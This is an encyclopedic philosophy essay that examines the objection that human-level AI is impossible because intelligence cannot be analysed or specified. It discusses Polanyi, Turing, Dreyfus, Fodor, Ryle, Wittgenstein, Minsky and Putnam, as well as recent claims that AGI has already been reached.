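# Can intelligence be analysed and duplicated? The objection from the concept of intelligence to human-level AI

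## What the objection says, and what "analysis" and "duplication" mean

Human-level AI is an artificial system that matches people across the range of mental tasks. Researchers have tried to build one since the 1950s, and for almost as long some philosophers and scientists have argued that nobody can. Some appeal to consciousness or the soul, others to theorems of mathematical logic. Defenders of a different objection, the objection from the concept of intelligence, hold that intelligence is not the kind of thing people can analyse, and that people cannot reproduce in a machine what they cannot analyse.

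Ernst Pöppel, a neuroscientist at the Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, states the objection briefly and bluntly in *An Extraterrestrial Observation About Human Hubris* (2015). He was answering a question from the website Edge.org about machines that think, and he wrote as a robot sent to Earth to watch people. The robot finds it funny that humans want to build something to match their intelligence when they do not know what they mean by the word. It says there is "nothing like 'intelligence' which can be extracted as a precise concept", and that anyone who wants to simulate the mental machinery should first find out what there is to simulate. It considers this impossible "at present" because psychology and the neurosciences lack even a classification of mental functions.

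The robot is a joke, but Pöppel means the two claims seriously. He limits them with the words "at present", so a better science might fill the gap he describes. To conclude that human-level AI is impossible, a critic has to add that no science will ever fill it.

The founders of AI research had started from the opposite assumption. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (August 1955), McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to fund a summer's work by ten people. The work would proceed from the conjecture that people could, at least in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They did not define intelligence, an omission that *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes to the practical need to secure funding.

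Pöppel and the Dartmouth group contradict each other less directly than it seems. The Dartmouth conjecture is about individual features of intelligence, and a person could believe that each feature has a precise description while doubting that the word "intelligence" has a precise meaning. The conjecture also holds that a good enough description is *sufficient* for a machine to simulate a feature, whereas the objection requires that a description be *necessary*. Someone who refuted the conjecture would have ruled out one way to build a thinking machine, but would still have to show that there is no other.

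### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The analysis premise: nobody can analyse intelligence.
2. The construction premise: nobody can duplicate in a machine what nobody can analyse.
3. The conclusion: nobody can duplicate intelligence in a machine.

The argument's form is valid. The construction premise applies to anything that nobody can analyse, so if intelligence is such a thing, the conclusion follows. But it follows only if "analyse" means the same in both premises. If it means "define the word" in the analysis premise and "draw up a blueprint" in the construction premise, both premises could be true and the conclusion false, because a thing could have a blueprint but no definition. A critic could repair the argument by adding the premise that whatever lacks a definition also lacks a blueprint, but that premise would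 need its own defence.

Fire illustrates the difference between the two meanings. A person may lack an account of the *concept* of fire, which is a rule for which things count as fire. A candle flame surely counts, but it is less clear whether a glowing coal or a spark does. A person may also lack an account of the *property*, which is what burning is. For most of history people had neither. As late as the eighteenth century, leading chemists explained burning as the release of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. People still made real fire. Breeders likewise turned wolves into dogs without a theory of heredity or a definition of a dog.

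So if the construction premise is to hold for intelligence, building a machine must differ in some relevant way from making a fire or breeding dogs. Defenders of the premise argue that a fire-maker only brings fuel and spark together and leaves the rest to chemistry, and a breeder starts with a living animal, whereas a computer does only what a program specifies, and a program is itself an exact description. Much of the modern dispute is about whether this difference still holds when the program comes out of a training process and no person wrote it line by line.

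Some people accept one premise without the other. The physicist David Deutsch holds something close to the construction premise and rejects the conclusion. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a term that many authors use for roughly human-level AI) must be possible, because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to emulate any physical object as finely as one likes, given enough time and memory. Yet he thinks that nobody will build an AGI before philosophy advances, because without Karl Popper's theory of knowledge one cannot even begin to guess what functions the program must have. Deutsch therefore thinks that we lack the analysis but can obtain it. He also wants an unusual kind of analysis, an explanation of general intelligence rather than a list of requirements, because he denies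 in the full essay, *Creative blocks*, that anyone can specify this ability the way programmers specify everything else they write.

### Four readings of the analysis premise

On the plainest reading, to analyse intelligence is to define it. A classical analysis of a concept gives conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for something to fall under it. For example, a triangle is a closed plane figure with three straight sides. Nobody has produced an analysis of this kind for intelligence that most others accept. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a survey from some twenty years earlier that had collected more than seventy definitions. John McCarthy, who coined the name "artificial intelligence", conceded late in his career that the problem was unsolved. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he defined intelligence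 as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". But when he asked whether there was a solid definition that did not depend on human intelligence, he answered "Not yet", because researchers could not say in general which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent.

Other critics care little about the word "intelligence" but deny that the capacity has a specification, meaning a finite and exact description of what a system must do, complete enough to build from. Michael Polanyi and Hubert Dreyfus reached this view through tacit knowledge, the skill that its owner can use but cannot fully put into words. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reached it through mathematics. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) argues that there can be no mathematical models of the behaviour that occurs in human dialogue, and so no programs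 that implement such models. It concludes that there can be no AGI, because a machine must be able to emulate dialogue to count as AGI.

Landgrebe and Smith's newest statement, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), widens their claim from dialogue to the whole organism. They reason that computers execute algorithms and algorithms implement models, so no amount of computation will reproduce behaviour that nobody can adequately model. Their account of what a computer is therefore includes the construction premise. They call themselves strict materialists, and they grant that partial models exist, including large language models. They claim that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions for a brain, not that its workings would be uncomputable if someone knew them. Even a perfect definition of "intelligence" would not affect this argument.

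There may also be no single thing to analyse. Ludwig Wittgenstein used the term "family resemblance" for cases that share a name because of overlapping likenesses, with no feature common to all. His example was games. Some have winners, some need skill, and a child can play some alone against a wall. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) raises the possibility that intelligence is likewise a family of loosely related abilities, all shaped by culture, development and circumstance. On the strictest form of this view, people do not have general intelligence either. In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) call that position coherent but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI.

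The remaining possibility is that whether something is intelligent depends partly on whoever is judging it. Philosophers call a concept response-dependent when its application depends partly on how suitable observers respond. Many of them think colour is like this, so that to be red is, in part, to look red to people with normal sight in ordinary light. An early definition of the artificial intelligence problem also refers to observers' responses. McCarthy (1956), in *People Interested in the Artificial Intelligence Problem*, a mailing list that now follows the typescript of the Dartmouth proposal, described the goal as a machine whose behaviour people would call intelligent if they saw it in a human. If the reference to what people would call intelligent is more than a convenience, even a complete account of the machine would leave out part of what makes it intelligent, namely how people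 would respond to it.

Each sense of "analysis" calls for its own construction premise.

| If "analysis" means | the construction premise must be |
|---|---|
| a definition of the word | Nobody can build a thing whose name nobody can define. |
| a finite specification of the capacity | Nobody can build a machine to do what nobody can specify. |
| an account of one property that all intelligent beings share | Nobody can build an instance of a kind whose members share no one property. |
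| an account that leaves observers out | Nobody can build a thing whose nature depends partly on its observers. |

A critic's evidence has to come from the same row as the claim it supports. Psychologists' disagreement about the definition of intelligence belongs to the top row, and it doesn't support a claim about specifications without a further argument connecting the two. McCarthy conceded the analysis premise in two rows and still kept his programme. He admitted that there was no solid definition of intelligence, and he answered "No" to the question whether intelligence is a single thing. He thought it involves many mechanisms, only some of which researchers understood. He even tied the abilities of the programs of his day to the mechanisms that designers understood well enough to put into them, which is a kind of construction premise. But he never granted that any of the mechanisms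 would remain beyond understanding.

*Artificial Intelligence?*, a blog essay from Oxford University Press, makes a related argument that fits in no row of the table. It claims that no machine can be intelligent, because intelligence is an intuitive grasp of meaningful relations in the world, which requires a body and a language, and that ascribing intelligence to a program is a category mistake. This argument starts from an account of what intelligence is and does not need the premise that intelligence resists analysis.

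### What it would take to duplicate intelligence, and to know it

Simulating a process means reproducing its outward course without necessarily having the thing itself, while duplicating it means producing another real instance, whatever that instance is made of. A simulated storm produces no rain, but a simulated adding machine gives real sums. The Dartmouth proposal uses "simulate" in the second way when it states that a computer can simulate any machine that does a job. A few paragraphs later it refers to a "truly intelligent machine", so the distinction seems not to have been important for its purposes. *Artificial Intelligence*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds the condition that the intelligence be "made, not grown", which rules out having children as a way of duplicating intelligence.

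Critics disagree about whether a computer could fully simulate a mind. John Searle allowed that a computer might simulate a mind but denied that the simulation would be a mind. Landgrebe and Smith (2023) argue in *Why machines do not understand* that machines can at best emulate the human mind and body in part, as a forecast partly emulates the weather. If they are right, a machine will fall short in ways that an observer could in principle detect, but it need not if only Searle is right.

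The meaning of "human-level" is no more settled. McCarthy meant programs that solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as people do. Deutsch sets a higher standard, under which a program that lacked even one cognitive ability characteristic of people would not qualify. Chen, Belkin and colleagues look for increasingly strong evidence instead of a single test. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego describes the steps, which run from ordinary conversation, through olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems, to revolutionary discoveries that few humans ever make. Chen, Belkin and colleagues do not require the last step. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the phrase has no well-defined reference point, since people differ enormously and nobody has fixed which tasks count, how to add up the scores, or how much time and equipment people and machines may each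 use.

The objection can conclude either that nobody could build human-level AI or that nobody could know they had built it. Either conclusion could be true without the other. A laboratory might build human-level AI by luck and have no way to confirm that it had, or it might know exactly what would count as human-level AI and never build it. The conclusion about knowledge needs a different second premise, that nobody can *recognise* what nobody can analyse, and it does not rule out human-level AI.

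Recent claims illustrate the problem of recognition. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI had arrived. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold.

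Naming a definition would not have ended the argument. One claim is that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones tested this claim against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Definitions based on task performance supported it, but those based on a ladder of capabilities, on psychometric profiles and on the efficiency of learning new skills did not. The economic definitions could not settle it without data on how much human labour the systems had replaced. A single author chose and scored the definitions, and nobody has yet repeated the exercise independently.

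## The view that intelligence cannot be fully specified

On 27 October 1949, at a philosophy seminar at the University of Manchester, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued with Alan Turing about whether anyone could ever specify a mind completely. The mathematician Max Newman and several brain scientists also spoke. A member of the department took minutes and marked them as a rough draft, so they give the gist of each remark but not always the exact words. Blum (2010) published them in *Michael Polanyi*, along with the statement Polanyi had written for the meeting.

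### The Manchester seminar

In his statement Polanyi assumed that a computer can do exactly what people can formalise, that is, reduce to handling symbols by exact rules. He looked for something that minds do and nobody can formalise, and thought he had found it in the work of Kurt Gödel, who had proved that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. A mathematician who reflects on the proof can see that such a statement is true, add it to the axioms and start again. Polanyi held that no machine could continue in this way. Newman answered that a definite rule generates the new statements, so a machine can generate them too. Newman did not expect logic to settle the dispute. He wanted to test by experiment the doubters' belief that a machine can do nothing radically new, and he was interested in whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper.

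Polanyi also argued, without relying on mathematics, that explicit rules cannot ensure their own sensible application to particular cases, because any rule for applying them would itself need to be applied. He used this to explain why a body of interpretation grew up around the French and Swiss legal codes even though lawmakers had tried to bind judges to a strict application of the law. He quoted Kant, who had concluded from the same regress that judgement is a talent which "cannot be taught, but must be practised", and inferred that a faculty nobody can teach cannot be built into a machine. This inference uses only the first half of Kant's remark. If people acquire judgement by practice, a machine might be able to as well, and Polanyi did not address that possibility in his statement.

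In the discussion recorded in *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Jack Copeland's edition of the minutes, Turing pointed out that when he adds up figures on a blackboard, he consciously follows a method while his neural machinery runs unconsciously. Polanyi took this to suggest that people could eventually specify even the grasp of meaning, and he objected that a mind, unlike a machine, cannot be fully specified. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that it would be impossible to find out the program inside even quite a simple machine, and that "we are in the same position as regards the brain".

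Turing's reply ends with the sentence "The conclusion that the mind is unspecifiable does not follow." The words are so faint on the typescript that Hodges, in *Discussion on the Mind and the Computing Machine*, transcribes them for readers of his facsimile. Copeland and Blum print them as part of Turing's reply, not as a comment by the note-taker.

Polanyi maintained that specifying a mind's operations does not specify the mind, because any such specification implies elements that are unspecified and, to that extent, unspecifiable. The remark is obscure in the minutes, but a passage Blum quotes from Polanyi's later book *Personal Knowledge* makes it clearer. A set of symbols and rules works as a system of proof only because somebody knows what the symbols mean, understands the axioms as assertions and acknowledges the proofs as proofs. Polanyi thought it legitimate to reduce these informal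 acts step by step, but nonsensical to aim at eliminating them all. Anyone who formalised one of them would still need an informal understanding of the new formalism.

Even if Polanyi is right about this, the informal acts belong to the person who reads and uses the specification, and it does not follow that anything is missing from the thing specified. An engineer has to understand a drawing of an engine before she can build from it, and no drawing explains how to read drawings, yet the engine she builds runs. To rule out a thinking machine, Polanyi needed the further claim that a mind works partly through such acts and that no mechanism can perform them. He asserted this, but Turing denied that he had shown it.

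Wolfe Mays, a philosopher who attended the seminar, thought that Turing had missed the point by treating mind and brain as the same. On his reading, Polanyi called only the mind unspecifiable, not the elements of the brain. That would allow for a machine modelled on the brain, but Polanyi had ruled this out in his written statement. He argued there that if the brain works as a machine, its functions cannot determine the mind, and that if they do determine the mind, the brain must obey "hitherto inconceivable laws". So in 1949 he meant to exclude computers of every kind, and he was willing to accept that this might require a new science of the brain.

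### What a cyclist knows

Polanyi is better known today for his account of tacit knowledge, which he worked out over the following decade and published in *Personal Knowledge* in 1958. Riding a bicycle was one of his examples. A rider who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, and the curve that follows tips the bicycle back up. This overshoots a little, so the rider turns left, and continues along a series of gentle bends. Physics gives the size of each bend. A bicycle that leans at an angle θ while travelling at speed v stays in balance if the curvature of its path is

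κ = g tan θ / v²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the same lean, then, a cyclist going twice as fast needs a quarter of the curvature.

Few cyclists know this rule. Polanyi observed that learning it would not help a beginner, because nobody can work out the ratio while trying to balance, and the formula leaves out other factors that matter on the road. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he summed up his view as "we can know more than we can tell".

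The example describes skill convincingly, but it does not support the claim that skills have no specification. The cyclist cannot state the rule of balance, while a physicist watching from outside can, so people can have skills that they cannot specify but others can. Tacit knowledge is a problem for building machines by asking experts how they do something and writing their answers into a program. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) quotes researchers at Rockefeller University and Cornell University Medical College who gave up after spending years trying to write a program to help doctors diagnose blood diseases. They explained that experienced physicians recognise patterns from enormous numbers of observations but cannot spell out how they do it, and therefore cannot transfer the ability to a computer. This inference holds only if spelling out a skill is the only way to transfer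 it.

### Turing on rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

A year after the seminar, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing reviewed the objections he had heard to thinking machines and called one of them "the argument from informality of behaviour". It starts from the claim that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every possible circumstance. A driver has rules to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault might make both lights appear together. The driver may decide that it is safest to stop, but that decision may cause another difficulty later. Turing agreed that rules to cover every eventuality appear to be impossible, even for traffic lights.

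Turing then reconstructed the argument that people draw from this, which is that if each man regulated his life by a definite set of rules of conduct, he would be no better than a machine, but there are no such rules, so men cannot be machines. The argument fails because a thing may be a machine without regulating itself by rules of conduct. Turing called the fallacy an undistributed middle, and most textbooks would now call it denying the antecedent. The same reasoning would show that Rex is not a dog, because he would be a dog if he were a spaniel, and he is not a spaniel.

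Turing suspected that the argument was attractive because it confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. He used "rules of conduct" for precepts that a person can act on and be conscious of, such as "Stop if you see red lights". He used "laws of behaviour" for laws of nature as they apply to a human body, for example that a man squeaks if someone pinches him. The argument's logic improves if the critic speaks of laws of behaviour instead, because a being that obeyed no such laws could not be a machine. But the critic then has to show that there are no complete laws of human behaviour. People can look for such laws only by scientific observation, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which anyone could say they had searched enough.

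Turing's example of a short program makes the same point more forcefully. He had set up a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-figure number, the machine returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough about the program from these outputs to predict its answer to an untried number. The program had a complete, short specification, which he had written himself, yet an observer could watch the machine for a thousand years and never discover it. Failing to find the laws of a person's behaviour therefore does not show that there are none.

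This is a good answer to anyone who claims that no specification of a mind exists. It is weaker against the construction premise, that people cannot build what they cannot specify. A critic who holds that premise may accept that the brain follows exact laws but argue that people will never discover them. Turing's program illustrates how that could happen. Answering this critic requires showing that people could build a mind without being able to specify it.

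### Dreyfus on rules and situations

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published the longest and best-known version of the objection in 1972, as *What Computers Can't Do*, and reissued it twenty years later with a new introduction. He criticised the research of the 1950s and 1960s, in which programmers tried to produce intelligence by giving a computer facts about the world and rules for using them. The philosopher John Haugeland later named this approach "Good Old-Fashioned AI".

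Dreyfus attributes four assumptions to the people who pursued it:

1. The biological assumption: at some level, usually that of the neurons, the brain processes information by something like on/off switches.
2. The psychological assumption: the mind operates on bits of information according to formal rules.
3. The epistemological assumption: people can formalise all knowledge.
4. The ontological assumption: the world, so far as it matters to intelligent behaviour, consists of facts that are independent of each other and of any situation.

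He thought that neurophysiologists had already discredited the biological assumption, since a nerve cell seemed to convey information more by its rate of firing than by single pulses. The psychological and epistemological assumptions are easy to confuse, and he used the example of riding a bicycle to distinguish them. A researcher who makes the psychological assumption believes that the cyclist unconsciously follows the rule of balance. A researcher who makes only the epistemological assumption believes that such a rule describes what the cyclist achieves, and that a computer could use it to achieve the same. Similarly, people can predict the motion of the planets by solving equations, even though the planets do not solve equations to move.

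Turing's distinction between conduct and behaviour belongs with the epistemological assumption. Dreyfus accepts that it refutes the claim about what people should do, but he objects that "laws of behaviour" can refer either to the physical movements of a body or to meaningful human action. He grants that bodies obey physical laws and that a computer with enough time and memory could in principle simulate a nervous system by solving the equations of its physics and chemistry. Such a computer would be processing information about chemicals, not about the traffic lights and people that the simulated person was thinking about. Its success would therefore not support researchers' hope of finding rules that connect facts about the world.

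Dreyfus also doubted that anyone could carry out the simulation. He cites H. J. Bremermann's calculation that no system, living or artificial, can process more than about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass. But this limit applies to brains as well as computers, and Dreyfus does not estimate how close a simulated brain would come to it. His concession about physics matters more than this doubt, because it means that his central argument is about programs that work on facts and rules, and that he has no objection in principle to a machine that physically reproduces what the brain does.

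The central argument is a regress, which Dreyfus takes from Wittgenstein. If all orderly behaviour follows rules, a speaker needs rules of grammar and meaning, rules for recognising the situations in which to apply them, further rules for applying those, and so on. For example, if someone says "The idea is in the pen" in a conversation about promising authors, a listener finds this odd but understands it at once. A program with rules about the sizes of objects and of pens could only reject the sentence or guess. A programmer can add a rule for this case, and another for bending that rule, but speakers can always depart from the latest rule and rely on the context to be understood.

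Since people do talk to each other, the regress must stop somewhere. For people, it stops when the situation makes it evident how to apply a rule. A traditional computer is not in a situation, so its designers have to stop the regress by making it respond directly to fixed features of its input, much as a frog's eye signals a moving black spot, and building everything else from those features. This works only if the world can be divided into features that mean the same thing in every context, which is the ontological assumption.

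Dreyfus tries to show that it does not, using a second regress. At a social gathering, what people are wearing matters, but the number of insects in the room does not. To tell which facts matter, one must first recognise the gathering, which itself requires picking out the facts that matter. A wider context would help, but one must recognise that too. The widest context is human life itself, which people never have to recognise from outside because they are already living it.

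This is why Dreyfus gives so much weight to the body and the situation. To see something as a chair is to understand how it relates to many other things, including the shape of human bodies, the institution of furniture and the fact that people get tired. He finds the same dependence in an example from Douglas Lenat, who led Cyc, a ten-year project to write common sense into a database. When readers see "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it", they know that "it" is the dog. If the second sentence is instead "She pressed her nose up against it", they know that "it" is the window. Dreyfus suggests that readers work this out by imagining themselves in Mary's place, with her desires and her body, and not by consulting facts about dogs and glass.

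Defenders of Cyc replied with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, but she had acquired common sense from books that others read to her. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had feelings, social skills and a body that moved around in the world. He is right, so her case leaves open whether a body is necessary. Dreyfus claims only that his opponents had ignored the possibility that it is.

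A human brain is a physical device that works without an infinite stack of rules, so the two regresses cannot exclude all physical devices. Dreyfus accepted this and limited his conclusion to what he called the information-processing level, "as opposed to the level of the laws of physics". He also mentioned a way out. Babies seem to be born with fixed responses to a few things, such as nipples and smiles, and a programmer might copy these reflexes and let the computer learn the rest. Dreyfus was sceptical because nobody could explain how a child gets from fixed responses to a flexible grasp of situations, and he noted that no one in AI was working on the idea.

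### Dreyfus on neural networks

By 1992 many researchers were working on neural networks, which are large sets of simple connected units. The designer of a network does not write rules about its subject, but supplies examples of inputs with the right outputs. A training procedure then adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network's own outputs come close. In his new introduction Dreyfus welcomed these systems as support for his case against the rule-writers. One of them, NETtalk, learned to read English text aloud. It began with random connection strengths and produced noise, but after many hours of training native speakers could easily understand its speech. Researchers who examined trained versions found no set of higher-order features that appeared consistently across different starting strengths. Dreyfus took this as evidence that a system can cope with a domain without first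 extracting a theory of it.

That conclusion counts against the construction premise, at least for narrow skills. If neither NETtalk's builders nor its training gave it a theory of pronunciation, then people can build a machine for a task that nobody has analysed.

Dreyfus nevertheless expected networks to fail as a route to general intelligence, and wrote that the approach was getting "its deserved chance to fail". His main worry was that a network has to generalise to new cases as people would, although any two things are alike in countless ways. He tells an unsourced story about an army project to train a network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well on the first photographs but failed on later ones. In the first set, the pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. A designer can prevent such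 mistakes by limiting the generalisations a network is able to make, but Dreyfus argued that the intelligence is then the designer's and will not carry over to other contexts.

Dreyfus was less critical of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. A backgammon program had played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, without expert advice, and reached the level of a good tournament player. Dreyfus called the method a small step in the right direction but raised two difficulties. First, a program that kept statistics on which features matter in which situations, and in which combinations, would soon have more statistics than any computer could store. Second, the rules of backgammon determine who has won, but nobody has a rule for how satisfying each action in a human life is, so the programmer would not know what to reward.

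These are forecasts about what engineers would achieve, and he presents them as such. He says at the outset that no one has proved even the old rule-based kind of AI impossible. He also thinks it reasonable to hold that people could in principle understand mechanisms in the brain and duplicate them in hardware to produce intelligence in restricted domains. He is pessimistic partly because so little is known about the brain and partly because he expected computer memory to remain far short of the brain's hundreds of trillions of adjustable connections. He ends with a dilemma between rule-based programming, which would require writing down everything that people understand by being human, and learning machines, which would need to share enough human concerns and human structure to generalise as people do. He thought success "at least as unlikely" with learning machines as with rule-based programming.

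### Fodor on inference that draws on everything

Jerry Fodor, who had spent his career defending the theory that thinking is computation, found a similar difficulty. Dreyfus accuses the young Fodor, among others, of taking that theory for granted. But in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor argued that the theory covers only part of the mind.

A computation, as he understood it, responds to the form of a representation, meaning its parts and their arrangement. These properties are local, in that one can identify them without looking at anything outside the representation. Logical deduction fits this well. A machine can derive "P" from "P and Q" by the shape of the sentence alone, whatever else it has in memory. But much everyday reasoning is a search for the best explanation or the best plan, which philosophers call abduction, and anything a person believes may turn out to be relevant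 to that search. A detective's theory of a burglary might be disproved by something she knows about tides. People also prefer the simpler of two explanations, and simplicity depends on how a belief fits with the person's other beliefs.

Fodor gave the example of a person who learns that there will be no wind tomorrow. This complicates her plans if she meant to sail to Chicago, but not if she meant to drive. The thought has the same parts in the same order, and so the same form, in both cases. A process that responds only to the form of that one thought therefore cannot determine how much it complicates her plans.

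Fodor considered two obvious repairs. The first was for a machine to take the person's whole set of beliefs as its input, so that every relation between them became part of the form. He thought this hopeless in practice, because the machine would have to go through everything it believed to draw even the smallest conclusion. The second was for the machine to use rules of thumb to pick out the few beliefs likely to matter. But choosing the right rule of thumb is itself a judgement about relevance, the kind of judgement the rules were supposed to replace, so Dreyfus's regress of contexts arises again in computational terms. Fodor did not think that neural networks solved the problem either, because a unit in a network is identified by its connections, and he could not see how the same belief could then belong to different sets of beliefs and matter more in some than in others.

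Fodor's argument is aimed at computation in general, so it applies more widely than Dreyfus's, but it is also less conclusive. His claim that a machine could not take everything into account is an estimate of how much computation this would require, not a proof, and the standard he sets may be too high. People often overlook relevant facts, and a machine that did no worse would be as good at abduction as they are. Computers can also handle some dependence on context. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the numbers that represent a word change with the words around it, so the model can treat "no wind tomorrow" differently in a conversation about sailing and in one about driving. However, this context is limited to the text the model is processing, which is much less than everything a person believes. Fodor himself concluded that nobody knows how the mind performs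 abduction, but not that it is impossible for a physical thing to do so, since people do.

### Written rules and trained networks

The regress that worried Polanyi and Dreyfus starts when someone tries to write down rules for when a remark is relevant or how to apply a law to an unusual case. The builder of a trained network does not try to write such rules. A defender of Polanyi might object that this changes nothing, because the network runs on a digital computer, where an exact rule governs every step. If rules cannot capture judgement, it should not matter whether they came from a programmer or from training. But the rules that the programmer writes are for multiplying and adding numbers, and they can be much the same whether the network is learning to pronounce English or to classify photographs.

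A trained network can be described exactly by its connection strengths and the arithmetic that uses them. In that sense it is as fully specifiable as Polanyi said every machine is. But its builders obtain this description through training and could not have written it beforehand. In the 1940s, John von Neumann suggested that for some abilities, a description in words might be longer than a plan of the mechanism itself. Landgrebe and Smith's objection also covers trained networks, but it concerns mathematical models rather than unwritten rules.

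Polanyi's examples and Dreyfus's regresses do not rule out a machine that acquires its abilities by training. They do make it doubtful that anyone could produce general intelligence by writing out the rules for it. The success of learned systems does not refute that claim, but it makes the claim a much weaker objection to AI. Engineers have trained language models on text without supplying rules of relevance or a human body, and these models can now work out whether Mary wanted the dog or the window.

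## The view that "intelligence" names no single property, or one that depends on the judge

A critic who says that nobody can specify intelligence assumes that it is a single thing. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt this. They hold that the word "intelligence" covers many abilities that share no common feature, or that whether something is intelligent depends partly on who is judging. Either view would explain why nobody has found a widely accepted definition. Whether either would prevent people from building human-level AI is a separate question.

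### Ryle on acting intelligently

In 1949, the year of the Manchester seminar, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle published *The Concept of Mind*. In it he argued against what he called the intellectualist legend, the belief that a person who acts intelligently first thinks of the right rule and then applies it. He replied that thinking of a rule is itself something people do well or badly. A chess player, for example, can recall a sound maxim when it is useless. If every intelligent act needed intelligent thinking before it, that thinking would need earlier intelligent thinking too, and nobody could ever start.

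Ryle located intelligence in the way a person does something: "My performance has a special procedure or manner, not special antecedents." A clown who trips on purpose may make the same movements as a clumsy man, but the clown trips at the right moment, where the children can see him, and without hurting himself. The audience admires the tumbling itself, not a second performance inside the clown's head.

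A single performance rarely shows whether someone is intelligent. A drunkard playing chess may make a brilliant move by luck, so a spectator would look at his other moves to judge whether he was clever. For Ryle, to call people intelligent is to describe what they can do and tend to do across many situations. Skill can show in more ways than anyone could list, unlike the brittleness of glass, which shows only when the glass breaks. Ryle made the same point about pride. Jane Austen had to describe the actions, words and feelings of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* on many occasions to convey her particular pride.

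Someone who hears all this and still asks where the intelligence is makes what Ryle called a category mistake. His example was a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks to see the university. The visitor has already seen it, because the university is the way those institutions are organised.

Ryle's account supports Pöppel's remark that there is no such thing as intelligence to extract as a precise concept. But it removes a reason to think that this matters to engineers. If there is no hidden thing behind intelligent behaviour, engineers don't have to find and copy it. They need a machine that does many things in the right manner and keeps doing so when circumstances change. A critic may rightly answer that nobody can list everything such a machine would have to do, but this repeats the argument from specification and has the same weakness against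 machines that learn.

### Family resemblance, suitcase words and contrivances

Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance allows a concept to be legitimate even if its instances share no single property. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he compared a concept such as "game" to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, not because one fibre runs its whole length. People explain the word by describing a few games and adding that these, and things like them, are games. Someone who learns the word this way isn't missing a hidden definition. If "intelligence" works similarly, a child learns it from cases such as solving a puzzle, seeing through a lie or finding the way home, and these cases need not all have any one property in common.

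This reading makes the analysis premise true, at least for classical definitions. But the corresponding construction premise is that nobody can build an instance of a kind whose members share no single property, and games are a counterexample. James Naismith invented basketball in 1891 without first having to discover what all games have in common.

Defenders of the objection can point out that basketball resembled familiar games in many ways at once, while a machine may resemble people in some ways and differ greatly in others. It might prove theorems but lose track of a simple story. Wittgenstein's account provides no rule for how many likenesses are enough, so some machines may be neither clearly intelligent nor clearly unintelligent. This is a problem for anyone who wants to date the arrival of human-level AI, but it doesn't show that every possible machine would be a borderline case.

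In *The Emotion Machine* (2006), Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, used the phrase "suitcase words" for terms such as "consciousness", into which people pack many different processes. He advised engineers to study these processes separately, since asking how *the* process works would get them nowhere.

His earlier book *The Society of Mind* (1986) gives the example of a child building a tower of blocks. Minsky imagines a process in the child's mind called Builder, which only switches on other processes: Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts on another block, and End decides when the tower is high enough. Add in turn relies on Find, Get and Put. None of these can build a tower alone, but they can when the right ones switch each other on in the right order. Minsky thought all intelligence worked this way. "The trick is that there is no trick," he wrote, meaning that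 people owe their intelligence to the variety of their mental processes and not to one perfect principle.

Hilary Putnam drew a much gloomier conclusion from a similar view. In the 1960s he had helped make the comparison between minds and computers respectable in philosophy. But in *Much Ado About Not Very Much*, an essay for a 1988 issue of *Daedalus* on artificial intelligence, he doubted that AI had taught anyone anything important about the mind. He suspected that intelligence might have no master program, only a great many separate mechanisms. Evolution often works this way, adapting whatever parts are at hand. If the mind evolved like that, researchers would have to write one clever program after another, and Putnam saw little reason to expect those programs to add up to human intelligence.

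One of Putnam's examples concerns induction, which is reasoning from past cases to new ones. As far as Putnam knew, nobody who had ever entered Emerson Hall at Harvard could speak Inuktitut. A simple rule of induction would therefore predict that an Inuktitut speaker who walked in would lose the language. No sensible person expects this, because people know that entering a building does not make someone forget a language. A machine that reasoned sensibly would need a huge stock of such background knowledge, and Putnam could not see how programmers would supply it.

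Putnam's worry was reasonable in 1988, when programmers still wrote most of a system's knowledge by hand. But it conflates whether a finished mind contains a master program with whether there is a general method for producing such a mind. A general method could produce a mind that has no master program. Engineers use one procedure to train a large network on varied material, and the network can acquire many unrelated abilities. Putnam's essay doesn't rule that out, though he was right that nobody had managed it.

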